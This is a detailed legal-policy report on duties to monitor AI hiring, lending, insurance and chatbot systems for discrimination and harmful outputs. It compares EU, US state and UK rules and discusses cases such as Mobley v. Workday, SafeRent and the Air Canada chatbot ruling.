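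If the screening model rejects thousands of women because they have worked part-time, and the insurer cannot justify the penalty, the software company would probably have to report it. A 2% gap in salary estimates is less clear-cut, because the draft doesn't say how large an effect is significant. Rejecting one candidate because of her name may be unlawful but would not be reportable on this reading.

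The large-scale test is a reasonable way to protect regulators from too many minor reports, but it makes reporting depend on someone knowing how widespread a problem is. The insurer might notice a dozen odd rejections and think little of them. The software company could recognise a pattern across 200 customers, but only if those customers tell it about their cases. It would therefore help if deployers told developers about cases that seem too small to report.

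The two-day limit could matter for discrimination because the software company probably sells the same model in many countries, so a fault that excludes women in one will often exclude them in others. It is unclear whether excluding women in several countries harms a "collective interest". The draft's examples of such interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions.

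The deployer must inform the developer "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer must take over the developer's reporting duties. If the insurer discovered on 1 March 2028 that the model had been discarding women's applications, it would have until 2 March to tell the software company. If the software company learned of the problem on 2 March, it would have until 17 March to report it, or until 4 March if the infringement was widespread.

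Once it has reported, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. An engineer who patches the model on the day of the discovery without the authorities being told may therefore put the company in breach.

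For medical devices, and for developers already subject to equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental-rights infringements. A maker of diagnostic software would still have to report discrimination, for example.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published the draft for comment on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. Several of the draft's lists end in placeholders for examples. The large-scale test could change before any developer of a hiring tool has to apply it.

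*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes the broader objection that the Act assumes systems with fixed boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly separate roles for each company, and that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, fit none of these assumptions. The paper also finds that the Act does too little about the fairness of agents' decisions. An agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and drops those who reply slowly may discriminate at a step that wasn't in the developer's instructions. The objection is a good one, though a duty to monitor a system throughout its lifetime suits agents better than a single test before launch would.

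### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad US state law to require private firms to look for discrimination by AI. It covered important decisions in fields such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", direct or indirect.

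Most deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment each year and after any substantial modification, and an annual review to check that the system was not discriminating. A deployer that found discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, and a developer would have had the same time to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

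Polis signed the bill with reservations. He objected to its complicated compliance regime and to its regulation of a system's results regardless of intent. The Colorado General Assembly postponed the start from February to June 2026. Before that date, it passed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

#### What the new act requires

The new act covers automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. A score meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking candidates. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business, but this does not extend to their hiring. The act would therefore cover the screening of job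 candidates for the call centre if it is in Denver.

The act gives candidates information and a way to challenge a result:

- Before using the system, the deployer must tell candidates that it will do so. A prominent public notice is enough.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the system's name, version and developer.
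- On request, it must tell the candidate how to correct inaccurate data, and offer "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.
- It must keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years.

By 1 January 2027, when the duties begin, the attorney general must adopt rules that give more detail on the notices and reviews.

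The act doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups. Its closest provision requires developers to supply instructions for use, monitoring and human review, but the act doesn't require deployers to carry out the monitoring those instructions describe. Developers must also give notice within a reasonable time of updates likely to materially affect the system's outputs. The insurer could take such a notice as a sign that it may need to test again, but it could also lawfully ignore it.

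Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be cured, the firm normally has 60 days to fix it before the attorney general may sue, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires in 2030. The act gives candidates no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under existing discrimination law, and complying with the act is no defence to a discrimination claim.

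#### Fault and void indemnities

If a candidate brings such a claim under state law, the court must allocate fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Suppose the software company knew its model marked down part-time work but told nobody, while the insurer ignored months of complaints from women. The court might put 60% of the fault on the software company and 40% on the insurer. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed or agreed.

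The act also voids any indemnity in which a developer or deployer promises to pay discrimination damages that result from the other's own acts or omissions. An exception applies to a developer that supplied the required documents and whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Insurance against these claims remains lawful.

This ban weakens the promise of result that clients like to obtain. In Colorado, the insurer can't make the software company pay for the insurer's own failure to act on complaints. It is less clear whether the ban also covers a contract between the insurer and the recruitment firm, because both may be deployers and parts of the provision refer only to contracts between developers and deployers. The ban should help monitoring, since a firm that has to pay for its own neglect has more reason to check for problems.

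#### Burden and protection

Critics of the 2024 law argued that it would cost too much, especially for firms that buy their software. Such a firm would have had to assess a model it couldn't inspect, then report its own failings to the official who could sue it. "Reasonable care" was also vague, since nobody could say in advance how much testing was enough. These objections are serious, but Polis's complaint about intent is weaker, at least for hiring, because US employment law had covered unintentional disparate impact for decades.

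Supporters of the 2024 law replied that people rejected by an algorithm can't protect themselves if they don't know it treats their group worse. Individual notices do little to reveal this, because each describes only one person's result. The 2024 law was much better designed to find such patterns, though the new act is better at correcting individual mistakes.

How much protection Colorado gave up depends on whether firms would have done the annual reviews honestly. The best evidence, from New York City, is discouraging.

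### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144*, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. If the insurer's call centre were in the city, the recruitment firm would have its own duties as an employment agency.

An employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the previous year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, based on how often the tool selects people in each group or how often they score above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

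The law doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability, and it sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a result showing that Black women are selected at half the rate of white men and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the published result may be evidence for a discrimination claim.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

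The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others could decide that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters officially treat the score as a guide can conclude that it needs no audit, even if in busy weeks they read only the forty highest-scoring applications. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

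*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors. It found that auditors, vendors and employers had to decide in practice what the law required because its definitions were vague, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools.

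Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because a candidate who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that the employer used such a tool. Random inspections would be better, together with a duty on every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses one. The record shows that publication alone doesn't produce compliance, but it contains little evidence on whether audits reduce bias when employers carry them out.

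### Rules for particular sectors

#### Insurance

Colorado's rules for insurers are stricter than its general AI law. A 2021 statute prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates, and requires them to maintain a framework for checking whether they do. The state's governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to health and private car insurers in October 2025. Under the regulation, insurers must document their tests for unfair discrimination, what they did about the results and how they monitor models for drift. They must also report to the state's Division of Insurance.

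The governance regulation doesn't specify a statistical test, but a separate draft for life insurance that the Division published in 2023 did. It would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from names and addresses, and to investigate further if a group's approval rate differed from white applicants' by five percentage points or more. A fixed threshold makes it clear which gaps require investigation, though a four-point gap could still be a serious problem.

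The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the US states, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version by late 2025. Under the bulletin, regulators expect every insurer to keep a written AI programme that includes testing for errors, bias and drift, and to check the AI it buys from others. The bulletin also suggests that contracts with suppliers include audit rights. A service provider that scores claims for an insurer should therefore expect requests for test results. The bulletin explains how regulators will apply existing insurance law, so it creates no new offence, and it sets no threshold or testing interval.

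#### Health care in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule under this section has required hospitals, doctors and health insurers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the ruling did not concern this duty.

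The duty to search for these tools is ongoing, but it depends on the tools' inputs. A hospital would have to find a kidney-function formula that adjusts for race. It could miss a model that never uses race but predicts patients' needs from their past spending, and so underestimates the needs of groups that have had less access to care. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the second model, but the duty to search does not clearly cover it. The rule does not require the hospital to report what it finds.

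#### Financial services in the United Kingdom

The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought into force in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It is a general rule that applies however a firm makes its decisions, including with AI. Firms must regularly monitor customers' outcomes, and the FCA expects them to check whether particular groups, including vulnerable customers and people who share a protected characteristic, do worse. The board must review a report on the results at least once a year, and the firm must deal with any problems it finds. Firms must also report serious problems to the FCA under its general rule on openness with regulators.

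If a UK insurer used AI to settle claims and customers with limited English received lower offers, the firm would be expected to notice. Because the duty concerns outcomes, the firm has to measure the same things whatever software it uses. The duty protects only customers, not people who apply to work in the insurer's call centre.

#### Lawyers

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) explains how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of the tools they use, protect clients' confidences and check the output as closely as the tool and task require. Partners and managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff are trained and follow those policies.

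The opinion warns that a tool built on biased material may produce discriminatory results, but it doesn't tell firms to measure how results differ between groups. Its checks cover one document at a time, so they would probably miss a tool's tendency to recommend lower settlements for women across 400 files. The opinion is also only advisory, and each state sets the binding rules.

### Laws on harmful outputs

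Statutes that require firms to monitor for harmful outputs mostly concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs that a user may be suicidal or may self-harm, and for referring that user to crisis services. California's *Senate Bill 243*, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a similar protocol and publish it. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made.

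Both laws exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service, so they would not normally cover the recruitment firm's chatbot. The chatbot could lose the exemption if the firm gave it a personality and encouraged candidates to chat about their lives while they waited for a decision.

Colorado's 2026 act also excludes chatbots that provide information, answer questions or make recommendations, on two conditions. The chatbot must not be intended, marketed or configured for use in a consequential decision, and it must be subject to an acceptable-use policy that prohibits such use. The exclusion no longer applies if the recruitment firm lets its chatbot reject candidates who give the wrong answer about working weekends.

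None of these AI laws would require the recruitment firm to check whether an ordinary information chatbot gives wrong closing dates or mocks people's spelling. The client has to rely on the contract for those failures.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must look | For what | How often | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10, 72 and 73 (from December 2027 for hiring) | Developer | Bias in data; continued compliance; serious incidents | Throughout the system's lifetime; no set interval | Regulator, within 15, 10 or 2 days |
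| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 for hiring) | Deployer | Risks and serious incidents | Continuously, following the developer's instructions | Developer and regulator; "immediately" for serious incidents |
| Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | Nobody has to test for bias | – | – | Candidate, within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency, through an independent auditor | Unequal selection or scoring by sex and by race or ethnicity | Yearly | The public and candidates |
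| Colorado's insurance rules | Life, health and private car insurers | Unfair discrimination; drift | Continuing | Division of Insurance |
| US insurance commissioners' model bulletin | Insurers, in states that have issued it | Errors, bias and drift | No set interval | Regulator, on request |
| Section 1557 rule | Health providers and insurers with federal funding | Tools that use protected characteristics as inputs | Continuing | Nobody |
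| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms | Poor outcomes, including for particular groups | Regularly; board report at least yearly | Board; FCA if serious |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers and their managers | Errors in AI-assisted work | Each piece of work, as the task requires | No separate report on monitoring |
| New York and California companion-chatbot laws | Operator of the chatbot | Signs of suicide or self-harm | Continuously | User; in California, also the state, yearly from July 2027 |

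## Liability for discriminatory or harmful results

Suppose the insurer's call centre is in a US state with no law on AI in hiring, so nobody has to compare how the screening model scores men and women. A rejected candidate can still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, and a candidate misled by the chatbot may have a claim for negligence. The firms will have to answer such claims with whatever records they made long before anyone complained, which is the main reason to monitor even where the law doesn't require it.

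### The steps of a discrimination claim

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passes in two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they measured ability to do the work. The Court held that Title VII forbids such barriers even when the employer means no harm. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991. A claim under section 19 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010* follows much the same stages.

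| Stage | US disparate impact (Title VII) | UK indirect discrimination (section 19) | Monitoring records that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Claimant identifies a particular employment practice | Claimant identifies a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone | Model versions, settings and cut-offs, with dates |
| The disadvantage | Claimant shows that the practice causes a disparate impact | Claimant shows a particular disadvantage to the group and to themselves | Scores and outcomes by group, at every stage |
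| The justification | Employer proves that the practice is job-related and a business necessity | Employer proves a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Evidence that scores predict performance in this job |
| The alternative | Claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt | Part of deciding whether the means are proportionate | Results from other models or settings that the firm tried |

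A woman whom the insurer rejects is unlikely to know that the model marks down part-time work, but Title VII lets her challenge the whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. The firm may then have to defend the entire model, unless it has logged how much each feature contributed to a score and can confine the dispute to part-time work.

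An employer cannot defend a discriminatory stage in its hiring process by showing that the final result was balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test bring their claim. The recruitment firm therefore needs figures for the screening stage even if the insurer hires equal numbers of men and women.

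A developer's general assurance that its model predicts success is weak evidence at the justification stage, because the employer must justify the practice for the specific job. The best evidence is the insurer's record of how well people with different scores later performed at the call centre.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. The Home Office had required staff to pass a skills test before promotion, and ethnic-minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, for reasons nobody could identify. Under this ruling, an insurer can't defeat a claim by pointing out that nobody understands the model it uses.

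The Act also applies directly to the recruitment firm. Section 55 covers firms that help people find work, and section 110 makes agents liable for discrimination they carry out on someone else's behalf. It is less clear whether a company that only supplies software counts as an agent.

A successful disparate-impact claim under Title VII can result in back pay and a court order, but not the damages for distress or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. A British tribunal can award compensation, but must consider other remedies first if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

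### Can the software supplier be sued?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that ran on Workday software. Every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Federal employment discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that a software supplier can be such an agent if employers give it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains her reasoning with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black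 colleges to employers who don't know it does so. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they had no intent to discriminate, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier counted as their agent.

Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not adequately alleged that it found candidates for employers. A recruitment firm does find candidates, so a plaintiff could pursue both theories against it. Lin also dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims but let his disparate impact claims continue.

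On this reasoning, a supplier is not an agent if its software merely applies the employer's own rule. Lin's example was a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40. Strydom (2026) concludes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that employers should be able to show which AI features they turned on, what criteria they set, and why. If the insurer sets a three-year experience cut-off, it is probably responsible for it, but if a supplier's model learned to penalise part-time work, the supplier may also be responsible.

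The agency theory is weak on control, because at common law an agent acts under the control of the person it works for, and an employer can't control a model it can't inspect. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the right to control is enough even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can override a recommendation, reconfigure or disable a feature, audit the outputs or end the contract. The power to end a contract is weak evidence of control, since every customer has it, but the power to override individual results is much closer to the control a principal has over an agent. Chang also points out that agency liability has applied to staffing agencies for decades without destroying that industry.

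#### What has happened since

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The legal standard at this stage is lenient, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, disagree, so an applicant in Chicago or Atlanta would find it much harder to pursue such a claim. In July Lin refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

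In June she had also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The same ruling let claims under California law continue, even for applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters in the state.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces old biases, which Workday disputes, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday filed its opposition on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks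 Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- The case concerns three features from two companies, and each employer chooses which to switch on.
- For most of the 15,000, no evidence shows that any of these features scored them.
- Applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages.

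The comparison of employers proves little, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. Comparing rejection rates by group, with and without the feature, would be more useful. The other points are stronger, and they show how much the second stage of a claim depends on records. The plaintiffs couldn't get the employers' applicant data from Workday. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court found that Workday did not control those data because customers own them under its contract.

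Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, the case has established that a software supplier can be sued as an agent, at least before this judge. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### Tenant scores and student loans

Two cases outside employment have ended in payments. SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts how reliable a tenant will be. Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a government housing voucher that would cover part of the rent. SafeRent scored her 324 and recommended declining her. When she appealed, the property's managers replied that they could not override the result.

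In *Louis v. SafeRent* (filed in 2022), Louis and other rental applicants argued that SafeRent's tenant-screening score relied heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and make up a large share of voucher holders, so the plaintiffs claimed disparate impact under the federal Fair Housing Act. SafeRent responded that the landlord made the rental decision, but in 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims on that ground.

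SafeRent settled without admitting fault, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, including legal fees. For five years it may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers, unless an outside body that the plaintiffs accept has validated the score. A settlement sets no precedent, but the case shows why a supplier can't rely on the customer having the final say, since a landlord who will not override the score has in practice left the decision to the supplier.

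The Massachusetts attorney general's settlement with Earnest, a student lender, deals more directly with monitoring. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One of Earnest's models for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of the applicant's former college. According to the attorney general, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, who were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

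Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million. It agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule in this way, and to set up written policies, an inventory of its models, regular fair-lending tests and reports to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations, so it is uncertain whether failing to test would have been unlawful by itself. But the attorney general treated that failure as part of the wrongdoing under state consumer law and federal credit law, and a Massachusetts lender would be unwise to expect different treatment.

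### A chatbot's wrong answer

Liability for harmful outputs does not depend on anyone's protected characteristics. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

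Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it gave him inaccurate information through a lack of reasonable care, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

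In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812.02, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong information. The airline lost partly because it had not shown that it took reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A record of regular checks might have helped it show that care. The sum is trivial, and the decision does not bind other courts.

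A candidate who misses the insurer's closing date because of its chatbot would find it harder to recover compensation, since she can't easily prove that she would have got the job. If the chatbot tells 400 new employees the wrong notice period or pension deadline, their losses are much easier to calculate.

### Federal retreat and state expansion

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared it US policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring that January. In September it decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases and leave complainants to sue on their own. The Justice Department repealed its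 disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds in December. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also took steps to remove disparate impact from its lending rules.

None of this changed Title VII, which only Congress can amend. An employer's risk of a federal investigation has fallen sharply, but its risk of a private lawsuit has not. A later administration could also revive enforcement.

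Several states have gone the other way:

- California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. As Chang notes, they define an agent to include anyone who carries out a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through such a system.
- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. They cover housing and lending as well as employment, and apply to automated tools.
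- Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions, or using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions.

Colorado has also kept liability for discrimination, with its own rules on dividing fault and on indemnities. The federal government may contest some of these laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

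#### The arguments over disparate impact

According to the April order, disparate-impact liability treats almost any difference between groups as discrimination, which pushes employers to hire by race so that their numbers balance. Employers do face this pressure. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a 2003 promotion exam for firefighters because few Black candidates had scored well enough and it feared a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination against the candidates who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

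Defenders of the law reply that it has never banned every gap between groups, since an employer can keep a rule that the job requires. They also argue that a law against only intentional discrimination misses most of the ways software disadvantages people. The penalty for part-time work, for example, arose without anyone at the insurer or the recruitment firm deciding to mark women down.

For screening models, the defenders of disparate-impact liability have the better case. A rule that covered only intentional discrimination would give each firm in the chain an incentive to know less about the software. The critics' concern about racial balancing supports limiting what employers do after they find a gap, as *Ricci* does, but it is little reason not to measure the gap.

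### The testing dilemma

Suppose the recruitment firm runs a comparison in March and finds that women reach interview at 75% of the rate for men. It investigates slowly and changes nothing until the autumn. If a rejected woman's lawyer obtains the March report, the lawyer has most of the evidence for the second stage of the woman's claim, and proof that the firm knew about the gap. Under *Ricci*, a hasty correction also risks a claim from the men. Together, these risks can make it seem safer not to run the comparison.

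A recruitment firm that doesn't test its results for bias can still face that analysis in litigation. It holds the applications, scores and rejections, and a court can order it to produce them. An expert can then make the comparison the firm avoided, and the firm will see the results years later, from the opposing party. The argument for not testing has some support in *Mobley*, where missing data have so far helped the defendant, Workday, but Workday is several steps further from the applicants than a recruitment firm is.

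The number of possible claimants grows the longer the bias goes undetected. If 30 women lose an interview each month because of the penalty for part-time work, a firm that finds the problem after two months has 60 possible claimants, while one that learns of it from a lawsuit after two years has 720.

Failing to test can also count against a firm directly, as it did for Earnest. Under California's regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence. A court can consider the quality, recency and scope of the testing, what it found and what the firm did about it. Testing can therefore help a firm's defence, but even good testing does not excuse a model that unlawfully disadvantages women, and results that nobody acted on may count against the firm.

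British public bodies have a stricter duty. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition in public places. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it held that the force had broken the law by not taking reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer's refusal to share its training data did not excuse this failure. The duty also applies to private firms when they carry out public functions, but not in their ordinary commercial work.

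#### What legal privilege can protect

In the US, attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from an opponent when their purpose is legal advice. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in *Mobley* ruled that the privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. How much Workday can withhold is less clear. CDF Labor Law describes the internal testing data as protected, while a PYMNTS summary reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its audits. Both could be accurate if the court distinguished ordinary business records from the lawyers' selection of them.

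The ruling makes testing safer, but a firm generally can't both use a test to defend itself and keep the details privileged. Workday told the press that "we rigorously test our products", according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If it wants to use its test results to convince a jury of this, it will probably have to show them to the plaintiffs. Charles River Associates, a consultancy with an interest in selling audits, rightly argues in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025) that assurances of neutrality are insufficient when a system works as a black box.

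Privilege is also a poor fit for routine monitoring. Engineers need the monthly figures to fix the model, the insurer may be entitled to them under its contract, and some laws require firms to publish or report them. Copying a lawyer into every email does not turn business records into legal advice. In England, privilege for litigation documents normally applies only if the firm expects a case and prepares the documents mainly for that case, so it would not cover a monthly check.

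US lenders have a narrower protection under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that voluntarily tests itself and takes corrective action when it finds a likely violation can keep the results from regulators and claimants. The test must produce information that isn't in the loan files, for example by using invented applicants, so a comparison of real approval rates wouldn't qualify. The lender loses the protection if it uses the results in its own defence.

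The recruitment firm would do best to separate its routine monitoring from legal investigations. It can run its regular comparisons as ordinary business, assuming that a judge may one day read them. When a comparison shows a serious gap, the firm can ask lawyers to direct an investigation into whether the gap is unlawful and what the firm may do about it. Its ordinary records should still show when it found the gap, who took charge and what changed. If the firm keeps its whole response privileged, it will have little evidence to show a court that it acted on the gap.

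## Obtaining data on protected characteristics

The recruitment firm knows which of its 1,000 applicants reached interview, but it can't tell whether ethnic-minority candidates did worse, because it never asked anyone's ethnicity. A model can still discriminate through proxies when it has no ethnicity data, and without that data the firm won't notice.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of a government office that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from home. Its software uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. Any of these could act as a proxy for ethnicity, and the office can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity. Published figures on ethnicity by postcode probably won't be enough, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who receive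 grants.

The law often restricts the data that such a check needs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle prohibits firms from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a firm can compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders must collect applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not do so for other credit. UK law is more permissive, as the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, subject to safeguards.

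### What Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits

The AI Act originally made an exception to the GDPR's prohibition only for developers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum gives the example of a developer in Greece that rents a hiring tool to an employer in the Netherlands. The Dutch employer could not use the exception, although it knew its applicants better than the developer did.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that exception with Article 4a, which also covers deployers and systems that are not high-risk. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that scoring tools for public permits and licences can shut groups out of public services. The permission already applies, so developers can start work before their own duties begin.

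The European Union's *Art. 4a AI Act* distinguishes between firms as follows.

| Firm | Does the AI Act require it to look for bias in data? | What Article 4a lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Yes, under Article 10 | Use sensitive data to carry out that duty |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Use sensitive data to find and correct biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
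| Developer or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | The same as a deployer of a high-risk system |

#### The "strictly necessary" test

All of these firms may use sensitive data only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed lowering the standard to "necessary" for developers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for the stricter wording, and the final law uses it. They also wanted to limit the permission for lower-risk systems to cases where the danger from bias is "sufficiently serious", but the final article does not include those words.

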